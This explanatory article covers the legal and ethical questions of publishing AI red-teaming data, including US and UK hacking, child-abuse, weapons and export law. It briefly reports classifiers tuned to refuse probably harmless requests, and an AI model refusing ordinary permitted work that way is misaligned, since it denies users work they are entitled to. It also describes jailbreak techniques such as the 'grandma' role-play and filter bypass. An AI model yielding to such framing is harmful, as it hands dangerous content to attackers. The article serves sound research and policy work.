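# Safe harbours and published guidelines for releasing red-teaming data on AI models

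## What is red-teaming data, and why is publishing it difficult?

Red-teaming an AI model means testing it by trying to make it behave in ways its developer forbids. Testers ask a chatbot for instructions it should refuse to give, record its responses and count how often it complies. Red-teaming data includes the prompts, model outputs, success rates, methods and tools from this testing. Developers use the data to repair a model, and outside researchers use it to check a developer's safety claims. An attacker can use much of the same data to obtain the forbidden instructions. Anyone who collects it has to decide how much to publish, under contracts and laws that mostly do not mention AI testing.

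The term "red team" comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used it for exercises that modelled Soviet behaviour, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024). In computer security, it came to mean a group that an organisation authorises to imitate an attack on its own systems. In AI, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to outsiders who test released models with or without the developer's explicit consent. Much of the legal difficulty arises from testing without that consent.

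### How developers protect a deployed model

A safeguard is anything a developer adds to stop misuse. The most basic is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. It doesn't always work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the company's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests about cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

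Developers therefore put filters around the model. These are usually classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the user's request or the model's answer and block what looks dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", which means the company sets its classifiers to block any request that does not look clearly safe, including some that are probably harmless. As a result, ordinary users get unnecessary refusals. Researchers also find recorded refusals hard to interpret, because an outsider often cannot tell whether the model declined, a filter blocked the exchange or the website cut the answer short.

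Users also accept the company's terms of service, a contract that includes a usage policy. The policy lists forbidden uses, generally including many that are legal. The company can enforce the contract by closing the account or suing. Companies also review past activity for patterns of misuse, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher-risk. A red-teamer who sends hundreds of forbidden requests can look much like an attacker in these reviews.

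A jailbreak is an input, or a way of writing inputs, that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The user usually keeps the forbidden request but changes its wording, framing or format so that the safeguards no longer catch it. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, meaning models whose files anyone can download, on 264 hazardous requests, first in plain form and then rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. The effect varied greatly between models, and three of the larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, possibly because they had learned to recognise the style of a jailbreak.

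How much a jailbreak matters depends partly on its breadth. Some unlock one narrow behaviour, while a universal jailbreak works across many kinds of forbidden requests. It also depends on uplift, which is what information or a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates uplift with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could would rate as severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

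### What a red-teaming dataset contains

Suppose a bookshop runs a chatbot and forbids it to reveal the endings of detective novels. A tester tries to make it reveal one and saves a record of the attempt. The table shows each part of this invented record and the risk that part would carry if the forbidden subject were a weapon.

| Part of the record | Invented example | Risk if the subject were a weapon |
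|---|---|---|
| Test question, or seed prompt | A plain request to name the murderer in *The Locked Pantry* | Usually low, since it shows only what the tester asked |
| Attack prompt | The same request, rewritten so that the chatbot answers | High for as long as the jailbreak works, because anyone can copy it |
| Output | The gardener, with the fish knife | Depends on accuracy and uplift; fixing the model does not make the answer less useful |
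| Success rate | 7 answers in 10 attempts, against none in 10 for the plain request | Lower, though it can point attackers to a weak model or a strong technique |
| Method and code | A script that rewrites any question in the same way | Highest if the technique is universal, since it produces new attack prompts on demand |
| Notes | Model version, date, settings, the tester's comments | Low, unless the comments explain how to adapt the attack |

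Attack prompts and model outputs stay useful for different lengths of time. A developer that hosts its own model can train a new filter that makes a published prompt useless within weeks, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Correct instructions for making something dangerous still work whatever happens to the model that produced them.

Researchers have made different choices about what to release. According to a review reproduced in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), the MHJ dataset includes 2,912 prompts from 537 jailbreak conversations but omits the model's answers and any content under export control. Maple and colleagues published their scoring rules and overall results but withheld the rewritten prompts, the code and even the names of the specific attack techniques. They also withheld each model's results for individual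 hazards, because they could not yet attach reliable margins of error.

Misuse was only one of Maple and colleagues' reasons for secrecy. Secrecy also protects the benchmark, because a developer can train a model on published test prompts and raise its score without making it safer. This second reason matters little for a researcher with a single finding and no test to preserve. Maple and colleagues also observed that nobody can take back a published result, which applies to a single finding too. They therefore treated each release decision as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm.

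If red-teaming data is withheld, outsiders cannot check a claimed success rate, because they lack the prompts and outputs behind it. For that reason, another benchmark, JailbreakBench, makes open release a condition of submission. The SORRY-Bench dataset uses a compromise called gated access, which means releasing data only to people who apply and are approved. There is no common standard. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, mostly by companies, and found that only three had led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Only one, by Anthropic, had produced a full public dataset, of 38,961 attacks.

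Publication can make a jailbreak more dangerous. One of the four measures in Anthropic's draft scale is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score on this measure, and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero. The scale measures only danger, not what defenders learn from a release. Anthropic endorses the long-standing view in computer security that responsible disclosure of software flaws helps defenders more than attackers. This is less certain for jailbreaks because, as the company notes, software flaws are generally easier to find and patch.

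### Invited and independent testing

Before releasing a model, a developer may ask its own staff, hired experts or government evaluators to attack it. Invited testers sometimes get access that the public never has, including versions of the model without safeguards. The developer's permission settles most questions about whether they may test, but the developer usually also sets the terms for publishing the results.

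Developers use similar arrangements for models already on the market. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five biosafety questions. OpenAI selected participants from applicants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, completions, findings and communications. In July OpenAI (2026) turned the scheme into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward, again with a non-disclosure agreement. Participants in such schemes can have the company's permission to test a model but not to share the results.

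An independent tester opens an account like any other customer and attacks the public version of the model. The developer does not choose the tester or the questions, and the findings concern the product that people use. But the tester has accepted the standard terms, which may forbid the requests the test requires. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that company policies did not allow researchers to jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini even to assess threats to US national security.

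### Testing and publishing as separate legal acts

Testing a model and publishing the results raise different legal questions. For testing, the main legal questions are whether the researcher had permission to use the system in that way and whether they got around a technical barrier. The two most relevant US statutes are the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which is the main law against computer intrusion, and Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which bans bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works.

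The risk in publishing red-teaming data depends mainly on its content. The law may restrict distribution of the prompt or output, or the researcher may have signed a promise to keep it confidential. A tester with full permission to run the test can therefore still get into trouble for posting an output. Another tester might breach the terms of service during the test but publish only a harmless percentage.

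*Protecting Security Researchers* (Evans, 2018) sets out an early and influential policy from the online storage company Dropbox, which treated security testing and publishing the results as separate matters. Dropbox promised not to sue people whose testing followed its rules. It also declined to control what they published, though it asked for reasonable time to fix a flaw first. A company could easily promise not to sue over testing and still restrict publication.

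Either act can lead to civil or criminal liability. In a civil case, a private party sues for money or a court order to stop the conduct. An AI company could sue for breach of contract, for example. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, and a conviction can bring a fine or prison. The CFAA allows both kinds of case, so a company can still sue if prosecutors decide not to charge researchers. A company can also use its powers under the contract to suspend a researcher's account without going to court, and the researcher may lose a tool needed for other work.

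In May 2022, the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. It added that breaking an access rule in a website's terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. JD Supra's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy* warns researchers not to treat the policy as a firm assurance, because it does not affect civil claims under the same act.

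### Good faith and safe harbour

Good-faith research is testing done to improve safety or security, in a way designed to avoid harm. The official US wording grew out of copyright law. Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption Is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015) reproduces an October 2015 exemption from Section 1201 that protected good-faith testing of certain consumer devices, vehicles and medical devices. *Accepted Practices for Good-Faith Security Research* points out that the Justice Department's 2022 definition closely resembles the Copyright Office's earlier one. The 2022 definition covers access to a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a manner designed to avoid harm. The researcher must also use the resulting information primarily to promote security or safety. Someone who finds a flaw and then extorts the owner does not qualify, even if they call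 their work research.

Because of that last condition, a researcher who publishes a working attack without considering the consequences may find it harder to argue later that the testing was done in good faith.

The definition also leaves a gap for AI, because it refers to a "security flaw or vulnerability". A chatbot may explain how to make a poison without any intrusion or broken code. Longpre and colleagues widen the term to include eliciting any behaviour that a usage policy normally forbids, which they call safety research, but the Justice Department's text does not include this. In *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*, Johnson (January 2026) reported on a voluntary framework from HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, that also covers people who study safety and other unexpected AI behaviour.

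A legal safe harbour is a promise or rule that a researcher who meets stated conditions will not face a lawsuit or prosecution. Companies began writing such promises into their policies for reporting software flaws. *The Archeology of Safe Harbor* (2026), a history of the wording, traces one line of these clauses to a 2014 template from the security company Bugcrowd. The template committed organisations that used it not to pursue or support legal action against researchers who followed their guidelines. In 2018, Dropbox went further by declaring that research within its policy counted as "authorized" under the CFAA, which targets access without authorisation. Dropbox also promised to say so if a third party took a researcher to court, but it could not guarantee that the researcher would win.

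A company that hosts an AI model can end a researcher's work by closing their account, so researchers need more than protection from lawsuits. A technical safe harbour is a company's promise not to suspend or restrict accounts used for good-faith research. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer both legal and technical safe harbours.

The usual rule for when to publish also comes from computer security. In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells the developer about a flaw first and publishes after an agreed time. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, adopted a 45-day period in 2000, and Google's Project Zero later set 90 days. Those arrangements depend on a known recipient who can issue a fix. A jailbreak may work on models from several companies, and Longpre and Appel (2025) write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*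 that the field has no shared system for passing such findings on. They write that many researchers report a flaw to only one of the developers it affects, or do not report it at all.

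## Can a researcher be banned, sued or prosecuted for testing a model?

A developer can ban a researcher for jailbreaking its model or sue for breach of contract, though it would struggle to prove that a few hundred prompts cost it much. Prosecution is the least likely of the three for someone who types prompts into their own account. The risk is higher for a tester who uses another customer's credentials, returns under a new name after a ban or disrupts the service for other people.

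### What the contract forbids

Longpre and colleagues pointed out that the prominent AI models, unlike search engines, require an account. Almost every outside tester of a hosted model has therefore accepted its terms. In a 2024 post for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, members of the same group wrote that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney often prohibited research into jailbreaks and similar flaws.

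Companies worded their rules against bypassing safeguards differently. OpenAI's 2024 terms of use prohibited customers from bypassing its protective measures or safety mitigations. Google's generative AI policy, revised in December 2024, prohibited getting around safety filters and gave manipulating the model as an example. Anthropic's 2024 usage policy prohibited jailbreaking unless the company had approved the work. Companies revise these documents often, so a tester should keep a dated copy of the version in force during the test.

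Rules of this kind apply whatever the customer's motive. A researcher who gets a model to describe a nerve agent, reports it and deletes the answer has broken the same clause as someone who wanted the recipe. Prior approval solves the problem, but according to the Knight post, companies had given it only to a relatively small group of researchers they chose themselves.

The quickest penalty is account suspension, which some researchers have faced. According to the Knight post, companies in 2024 often gave little information about how they enforced their policies and had no formal appeals process.

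A lawsuit is slower and gains the company less. US courts usually award damages for breach of contract to put the injured side where it would have been if the contract had been kept. A tester who paid for every request and then published a percentage has caused little loss of that kind, though the company might claim for the hours its staff spent investigating. It could also ask the court to order the tester to stop, which may matter more to a researcher halfway through a project than having to pay small damages.

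### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, step by step

*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) recounts that Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 as a narrow law and later added new prohibitions. The paper describes security researchers as among the law's most vocal critics, because of its rigid requirements and heavy penalties.

To commit the offence closest to red-teaming, a person must intentionally access a computer, do so "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtain information as a result. The dispute is about authorisation, because the other two elements are easy to meet. The law covers practically any computer connected to the internet, and the text that a chatbot returns is information in any ordinary sense.

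Congress did not define "without authorization". The plainest example is an outsider who has no right to use the computer at all and gets in with a stolen password. Congress did define "exceeds authorized access", which applies to a person who may use the computer but uses that access to obtain or alter information they are not entitled to obtain or alter. A red-teamer with a paid account would normally have to worry about the second phrase.

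For years courts disagreed about what could take away a user's entitlement. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) noted that some courts had treated a breach of terms of service as exceeding authorised access. If that reading had prevailed, a company could have made nearly any prompt a possible federal crime by forbidding it in its usage policy.

The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but department rules allowed him to use the database only for police work. The Court held, by six votes to three, that he had not violated the CFAA. Under the ruling, people exceed authorised access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases, but not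 when they have a forbidden reason for looking at information they are entitled to see.

The majority compared this to a gate that is either up or down. A password or permission setting can clearly lower the gate, but the Court declined to decide whether a written policy or contract also can.

### Does a jailbreak get past a closed gate?

After *Van Buren*, a researcher can argue that jailbreaking a model does not violate the CFAA, because the law concerns who may enter a computer system and which parts they may reach, while a safeguard affects what the model will write. On this argument, the company gave the researcher an account and invited them to send text to the model, and the researcher did so. The jailbreak did not open someone else's files, because the model composed its answer in response to the prompt. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report drawing on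 an expert workshop, also observed that many attacks on AI may not require unauthorised access, on which many of the CFAA's provisions depend.

A developer could reply that a classifier is a technical barrier, like a permission setting. It blocks certain answers to ordinary customers, and some companies give approved testers versions of the model without it. On this view, the company has reserved those answers for approved users, and a customer who bypasses the classifier obtains information they are not entitled to. The argument has some force where the company has separate levels of access. It is weaker where the only barrier is refusal training, because the same model is then receiving the same kind of message from the same account and producing a different answer.

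In 2020 a federal trial judge in Washington concluded that academics who planned to create false accounts on job sites, to test them for discrimination, would not commit a crime under the CFAA by breaking the sites' terms. The case did not involve a chatbot, but the academics' purpose and method were close to those of red-teaming. Other courts are not bound by the decision because it came from a trial judge.

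The other dispute was between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles to sell analysis of them. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied to pages that anyone could open without logging in. The ruling is less helpful to AI testers, who usually do log in. Later that year the trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000. A tester with a good defence to a hacking claim could likewise still lose a claim for breach of contract.

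How the tester reaches the model therefore matters a great deal, as the table sets out.

| What the tester does | Likely position under the CFAA |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaks a hosted model through their own account | Unsettled, but *Van Buren* favours the tester |
| Gets a hosted model to reveal another customer's stored files | Riskier, because the files are a specific part of the system that is off limits |
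| Opens a new account after the company has banned them | Riskier, because a federal appeals court held in 2016 that a company acted without authorisation when it kept using Facebook after an express order to stop |
| Uses a stolen key to reach the model | Clear access without authorisation |
| Sends so many requests that other customers lose service | Possible liability for damage, even with a valid account |
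| Jailbreaks an open-weight model on their own computer | No access to anyone else's computer, though the model's licence may still impose limits |

A separate part of the CFAA covers causing damage to a computer without authorisation. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* explains that the Act defines damage broadly, so corrupting someone's files or making a program unavailable would count. A single jailbroken conversation usually causes no damage, because the model stays the same for other customers. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants bad examples in a model's training data, could plausibly violate the Act, according to *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning*. The same concern would arise if a tester tricked an AI agent into deleting a company's files.

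### The loss that a company must show

A company suing a tester under the CFAA has to show damage or loss and fit its case into one of several categories. Some of these concern physical injury, medical care or threats to public safety, but businesses usually rely on the one for a loss of at least $5,000 within a year.

That is not much money for an AI company. If two engineers each spend 30 hours tracing a jailbreak at $90 an hour, the work costs $5,400, and the Act counts the reasonable cost of responding to an offence as a loss. The tester would argue that an investigation does not count if there was no offence to investigate. In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court also linked the Act's definitions of damage and loss to technological harms, such as corrupted files. A company whose only complaint is an embarrassing screenshot would struggle to show that kind of harm.

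Prosecutors can bring the basic charge without proving a $5,000 loss. It carries up to a year in prison for a first offence, or up to five years if the person acted for financial gain or to further another crime, or if the information was worth more than $5,000. The Justice Department's 2022 charging policy makes prosecution solely for breaking terms of service unlikely.

### Lying to a chatbot

*When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) raises a legal risk separate from hacking law. Researchers who probe a model's guardrails may feed it false information, and US fraud law punishes some kinds of false statement. Many jailbreaks are false stories. The paper uses the example of the best-known one, the "grandma" jailbreak, in which a user asks the chatbot to play a late grandmother who used to recite dangerous instructions at bedtime.

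The federal wire fraud statute requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. A tester who tells a model a false story about a grandmother gets a paragraph of text, which is an unusual kind of property and which the tester has usually paid for. Lying to the company's staff is more serious, because a researcher who invents a university post to get free credits or join a programme for approved testers has deceived a person to get something of value. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* predicted that prosecutors who charged an attacker under the CFAA would add a wire fraud charge, so a tester could face both. A company could also try to argue that a filter is a technical lock under Section 1201.

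### The Microsoft and New York Times cases

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had stolen its customers' API keys, the codes that identify a customer's software to a service and let the provider charge for its use. Microsoft said the group used the keys to reach its Azure OpenAI Service, wrote software that got around the service's content filters and sold access to others, who used it to make harmful images. It sued under the CFAA, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act and other laws.

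A court could decide most of Microsoft's CFAA claim without considering jailbreaks. The defendants had no right to use their victims' keys, so they lacked authorisation before they sent any prompts. They also made other customers pay and ran the scheme as a business. A researcher who uses their own account and reports the results does none of this. But Microsoft also treated the filter bypass as part of the wrongdoing, and a company could try the same argument against a researcher who had stolen nothing.

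*The New York Times* sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and as evidence it produced examples of ChatGPT repeating long passages from its articles. In February 2024 OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had paid someone to hack OpenAI's products. It argued that getting these results had taken tens of thousands of attempts, with deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. The *Times* replied that it had simply used the products to look for evidence of copying.

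The Knight post said OpenAI was trying to have the lawsuit dismissed because of the alleged hacking. But OpenAI asked the court to dismiss only some of the claims, and its legal arguments were about other matters, including the age of some of the alleged copying. OpenAI was the defendant and was not suing the *Times* under the CFAA, so to rule on the filing the court did not have to decide whether deceptive prompts are hacking.

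The conduct that OpenAI called hacking was very close to ordinary red-teaming. Someone with access to the product tried many prompts until it produced what OpenAI said it should not. The tester was unusual, though, because it was a newspaper already suing the company, and it had much more money than a doctoral student who might receive a letter making the same accusation.

Neither case involved a developer suing an independent researcher over a safety test. To argue that legal risk was real, the Knight post cited past CFAA actions against computer security researchers and, from generative AI, OpenAI's filing against the *Times*. These examples give researchers more reason to fear an accusation than to expect a lawsuit.

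### The UK Computer Misuse Act

The *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, the British equivalent of the CFAA, is in one respect harder on testers. Its basic offence is causing a computer to perform a function in order to gain access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. Using a program or making it produce output counts as access, so anyone who sends a prompt to a model is gaining access to it. The only remaining questions are whether the developer consented and, if not, whether the tester knew that.

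The Act's test is whether there was consent to access "of the kind in question". In 1999 the House of Lords, then the highest UK court, applied these words to an American Express employee who could open any customer's account on the company's system but had permission to open only those assigned to her. The judges held that permission to see some accounts did not extend to others of the same type. A developer could similarly argue that it consented to ordinary use of its model but not to jailbreaking. The terms that the tester accepted would help to prove that they knew this. The tester could reply that the employee looked at records she had no permission to see, while a jailbreaker uses the program that the developer offered to them.

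The basic offence carries up to two years in prison. Unlike the CFAA, the Act does not give victims a right to sue, so it has no $5,000 threshold. It also has no general defence for good-faith research.

The Act's most serious section, which carries the heaviest penalties, covers unauthorised acts that cause or risk serious damage. These are very different from testing a chatbot. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reported that two young men each received five and a half years in prison in July 2026 for attacking Transport for London (TfL). The attack caused an estimated £29 million in damage and £10 million in lost income. It was only the second conviction under that section.

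### A narrow British reform

The UK government has accepted that the Act causes problems for researchers. In December 2025, security minister Dan Jarvis told a conference that ministers were considering a "statutory defence" for people who find and share vulnerabilities, Computer Weekly reported. This is a rule in legislation that can protect a defendant from conviction. In May 2026 the government announced plans to amend the Act.

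The defence described in the press was much narrower. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited several unnamed people whom officials had briefed. They said the defence would cover only scanning internet-connected systems from outside for known weaknesses. A researcher would have to stop as soon as a weakness appeared, without confirming that it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify. Officials estimated that there were about 300 such people, or 0.4% of the nearly 70,000 in the profession.

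A jailbreak test would fail almost all of these conditions. It involves interacting with a model at length rather than scanning a server. A tester who had to stop at the first forbidden answer could not measure how often an attack works. Accredited researchers would also have to do the work personally. The Record noted that the proposals did not address whether testing by an AI agent would count, which matters because many red-teamers use one model to write attacks on another. Academics and hobbyists without accreditation would get no protection.

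According to The Record, the government mainly worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. Industry groups answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no difficulty prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, objected to the accreditation rule because it would "criminalise the individual, not the act". The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, so the final text may differ from the published account.

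Some police officers already reassure researchers informally. One researcher told The Record they had admitted to a senior officer that they entered a criminal's network during an investigation. The officer told them not to worry, because prosecutors would consider the public interest. Researchers and industry groups replied that nobody can get professional insurance or instruct staff on the basis of such assurances.

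By July 2026 the government expected to make the change through a forthcoming National Security Bill, according to *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform* by the CyberUp Campaign, which lobbies for a defence covering good-faith work. Members of the House of Lords also proposed an amendment to the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a separate measure on the security of essential services. The amendment would give ministers 12 months to review whether a defence was needed for the basic offence, what safeguards it should have and how other countries handle the matter, but it would not create a defence itself.

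Questions about jailbreaking involve both cyber and AI policy, which two different UK departments now handle. The Record's *Andy Burnham signals continuity on UK cyber policy* (2026) reported that the new prime minister abolished the science and technology department in July. Cyber policy went to the culture department, while AI policy and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, went to the Cabinet Office.

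The same reforms would let courts use Cybercrime Risk Orders to restrict people whom the authorities consider a continuing threat, even before there is enough evidence to prosecute them. Anyone who broke an order's conditions could go to prison. Poireault reported that the government planned to introduce the orders in late 2027 or early 2028. Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency wants them for cases like the London transport attack, in which one suspect, arrested at 17, broke his bail conditions twice. The orders are not intended for good-faith testers, but if a court imposed one on a tester before any charge, a defence to a criminal charge would not help.

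## When can publishing prompts or outputs itself break the law?

A developer can let someone test its model, but it cannot authorise the tester to distribute material that the criminal law forbids. In the United States, most red-teaming data is legal to publish. The exceptions depend on the subject matter and usually on what the publisher knew or intended. Some British offences are broader. A tester who makes or keeps a sexual image of a child commits a crime even without publishing it.

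### Sexual images of children

U.S. federal law (Title 18 of the U.S. Code) makes it a crime to knowingly receive, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material, including computer-generated images that a viewer could not tell from a photograph of a real child. Distribution carries five to twenty years in prison for a first offence. Possession carries up to ten, or up to twenty if the image shows a child under 12. A research motive is no defence, and prosecutors could easily prove knowledge against a tester who asked an image model for such a picture and saved it.

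Somebody who got such an image by accident might have a narrow defence to a possession charge if they had fewer than three images, let nobody but law enforcement see them, and promptly destroyed or reported them. A tester measuring how often a model complies would soon have too many images to qualify. Even a prompt that the model refuses carries some risk, because the same law punishes attempts. The tester could argue that they were checking for a refusal and never meant to obtain the image.

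In August, the Seventh Circuit considered in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) whether the Constitution protects private possession of obscene images that show no real child. Prosecutors accused Anderegg of using Stable Diffusion, an image model that runs on a home computer, to make hundreds of sexual images of children who did not exist, and of sending such images to a minor. The court upheld the dismissal of the possession charge, relying on a 1969 Supreme Court decision that protects private possession of obscenity at home and a 2002 decision that rejected similar government arguments about virtual images. Anderegg still faces charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor.

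The ruling gives researchers little protection. It binds federal courts in only three states, and it concerns a private home, not a university or company laboratory. The government also conceded that nobody could link the images to an actual child, which a tester may not be able to show. *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reported that many AI-generated abuse images come from open-source models whose training data included photographs of real abuse.

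Mithani found no federal protection for companies or researchers who want to test whether a model can produce this material. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its possession law, but a state cannot exempt anyone from federal law. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, has proposed a federal exemption. She suggested limiting it to a company's employees and contractors, because offenders might otherwise pose as safety testers. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a safe harbour covering good-faith prevention work. The UK has gone further, with a scheme for authorised testers.

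German law penalises generating, possessing and distributing these images, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026), a study of when people who create or provide a model are criminally liable for what its users make. Germany's criminal code exempts some acts that serve only official or professional duties, or a task agreed with a public authority, but this exemption does not cover publishing the images.

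Testers therefore look for indirect evidence. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, reasons that a model able to draw a child and a nude adult can probably combine them, so a tester can check for each ability separately. Removing one of the two from the training data may not prevent the combination. Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University told Mithani that her team had tested this with a harmless stand-in, a child wearing glasses. In preliminary results, the model could still produce that image after the team automatically filtered out about 94% of the training data for a concept such as children.

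In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), Kale, Portnoff and colleagues call for "image-free auditing", meaning ways to assess a model without producing illegal images. They note that no public benchmark exists for testing filters against this material. Outsiders therefore have no shared test for checking a company's claims about its filters, and they could not lawfully build one by generating the images.

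These offences concern visual depictions, so text falls under different rules. A written sexual story about a child can still be criminal if it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test, a work is not obscene if, taken as a whole, it has serious scientific value. Someone publishing a research dataset can therefore make an argument that would not be available if they posted the same text alone. Publishing working prompts for an image model is riskier than publishing text written to test a chatbot, because a reader can use the prompts to make illegal images.

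### Instructions for explosives and weapons of mass destruction

Federal law treats weapon instructions much more leniently. Section 842(p) of the federal criminal code covers teaching or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices or weapons of mass destruction, which include toxic chemicals and disease agents. The information need only relate "in whole or in part" to making or using the weapon, so an incomplete recipe can count. The maximum sentence is 20 years.

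A publisher commits the offence if they intend someone to use the information for a federal crime of violence, or if they give it to a particular person knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The section has no research exception, but an ordinary researcher has neither this intent nor this knowledge. Someone who posts a jailbroken answer about explosives to show that a filter failed does not commit this offence merely because a stranger might misuse it.

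The legal position changes when a recipient reveals a violent plan. In 2020 Jarrett William Smith, a US soldier, pleaded guilty under this section after giving bomb-making information online, including to an undercover agent posing as a would-be attacker. A researcher who read a similar message from an applicant and then emailed them the full dataset could face the same charge. Gated access brings a duty that open posting does not, because reviewers may learn what applicants want.

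The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) says that free speech concerns led to the section's narrow wording and helped delay its passage over three Congresses. Lawmakers had asked the Justice Department how much bomb-making information was available and how far the First Amendment protected it. The department reported that terrorist "cookbooks" were easy to find. The law Congress passed in 1999 punishes publishers for their purpose or knowledge and does not ban the subject itself. A shorter version of the report adds that a court might read the section to include advice on finding ingredients or escaping afterwards. If not, prosecutors could still charge conspiracy or aiding and abetting.

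### Nuclear Restricted Data

Separate, stricter rules apply to information about nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons, on producing special nuclear material, or on using that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it can be classified from the moment somebody works it out, even if that person never saw a government document.

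In principle, a chatbot's answer could therefore contain Restricted Data even if neither the developer nor the tester had access to secrets. The tester would probably not know, since confirming that a design detail is correct would require the classified information. To convict someone for disclosing it, prosecutors must show that the person intended to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, or at least had reason to believe the data would do so. The lesser offence carries up to ten years in prison. The Act has no exception for research or for information the publisher assembled from open sources.

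In 1979 the government used this law against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, was a journalist without access to classified files. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication, but the government dropped the case six months later, after others published similar material. No higher court ruled on whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional. A tester who gets a detailed answer on weapon design therefore cannot rely on the case as permission to publish that answer.

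### Information under export control

Two sets of US rules control exports of technical information. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, and the State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) cover military items. A chatbot's explanation of textbook chemistry is outside both, but specific know-how for producing a controlled toxin or a missile part may be covered. Just Security observed that model outputs could include controlled technical information, and said that one of the most fundamental questions in this area is who is responsible for the export.

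Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. Lawfare gives the example of an American red-teamer in Washington who sends biosecurity evaluation results to a British colleague in California. If the results contain controlled information, the message is an export to the UK. Whether it needs a licence depends on the information and the country. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers the EAR, says the rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

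Under either set of rules, only a wilful violation is a crime, and it can bring up to 20 years in prison. Civil penalties do not depend on intent, so a laboratory can be fined for an honest mistake.

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) exclude published information. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), treats unclassified technology and software as published once the public can obtain them "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting them on an open website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript or dataset sent to journal reviewers or conference organisers, foreign or domestic, if the researcher intends it to become public once accepted. It does not cover some encryption software or files that a machine can use directly to make certain firearms.

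A dataset on an open website can fall outside the EAR, while the same dataset under gated access can remain subject to it because approved users have promised not to pass it on. If the gated dataset contains controlled technology, sending it to an approved user in Berlin may require a licence. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers without clear guidance sometimes shared results only with close contacts, and they were concerned that this left the wider field uninformed. Private sharing, though more cautious, can also carry more export risk than publication. This is not a reason to post a dangerous recipe, since other laws still apply and the recipe is dangerous whatever its legal category.

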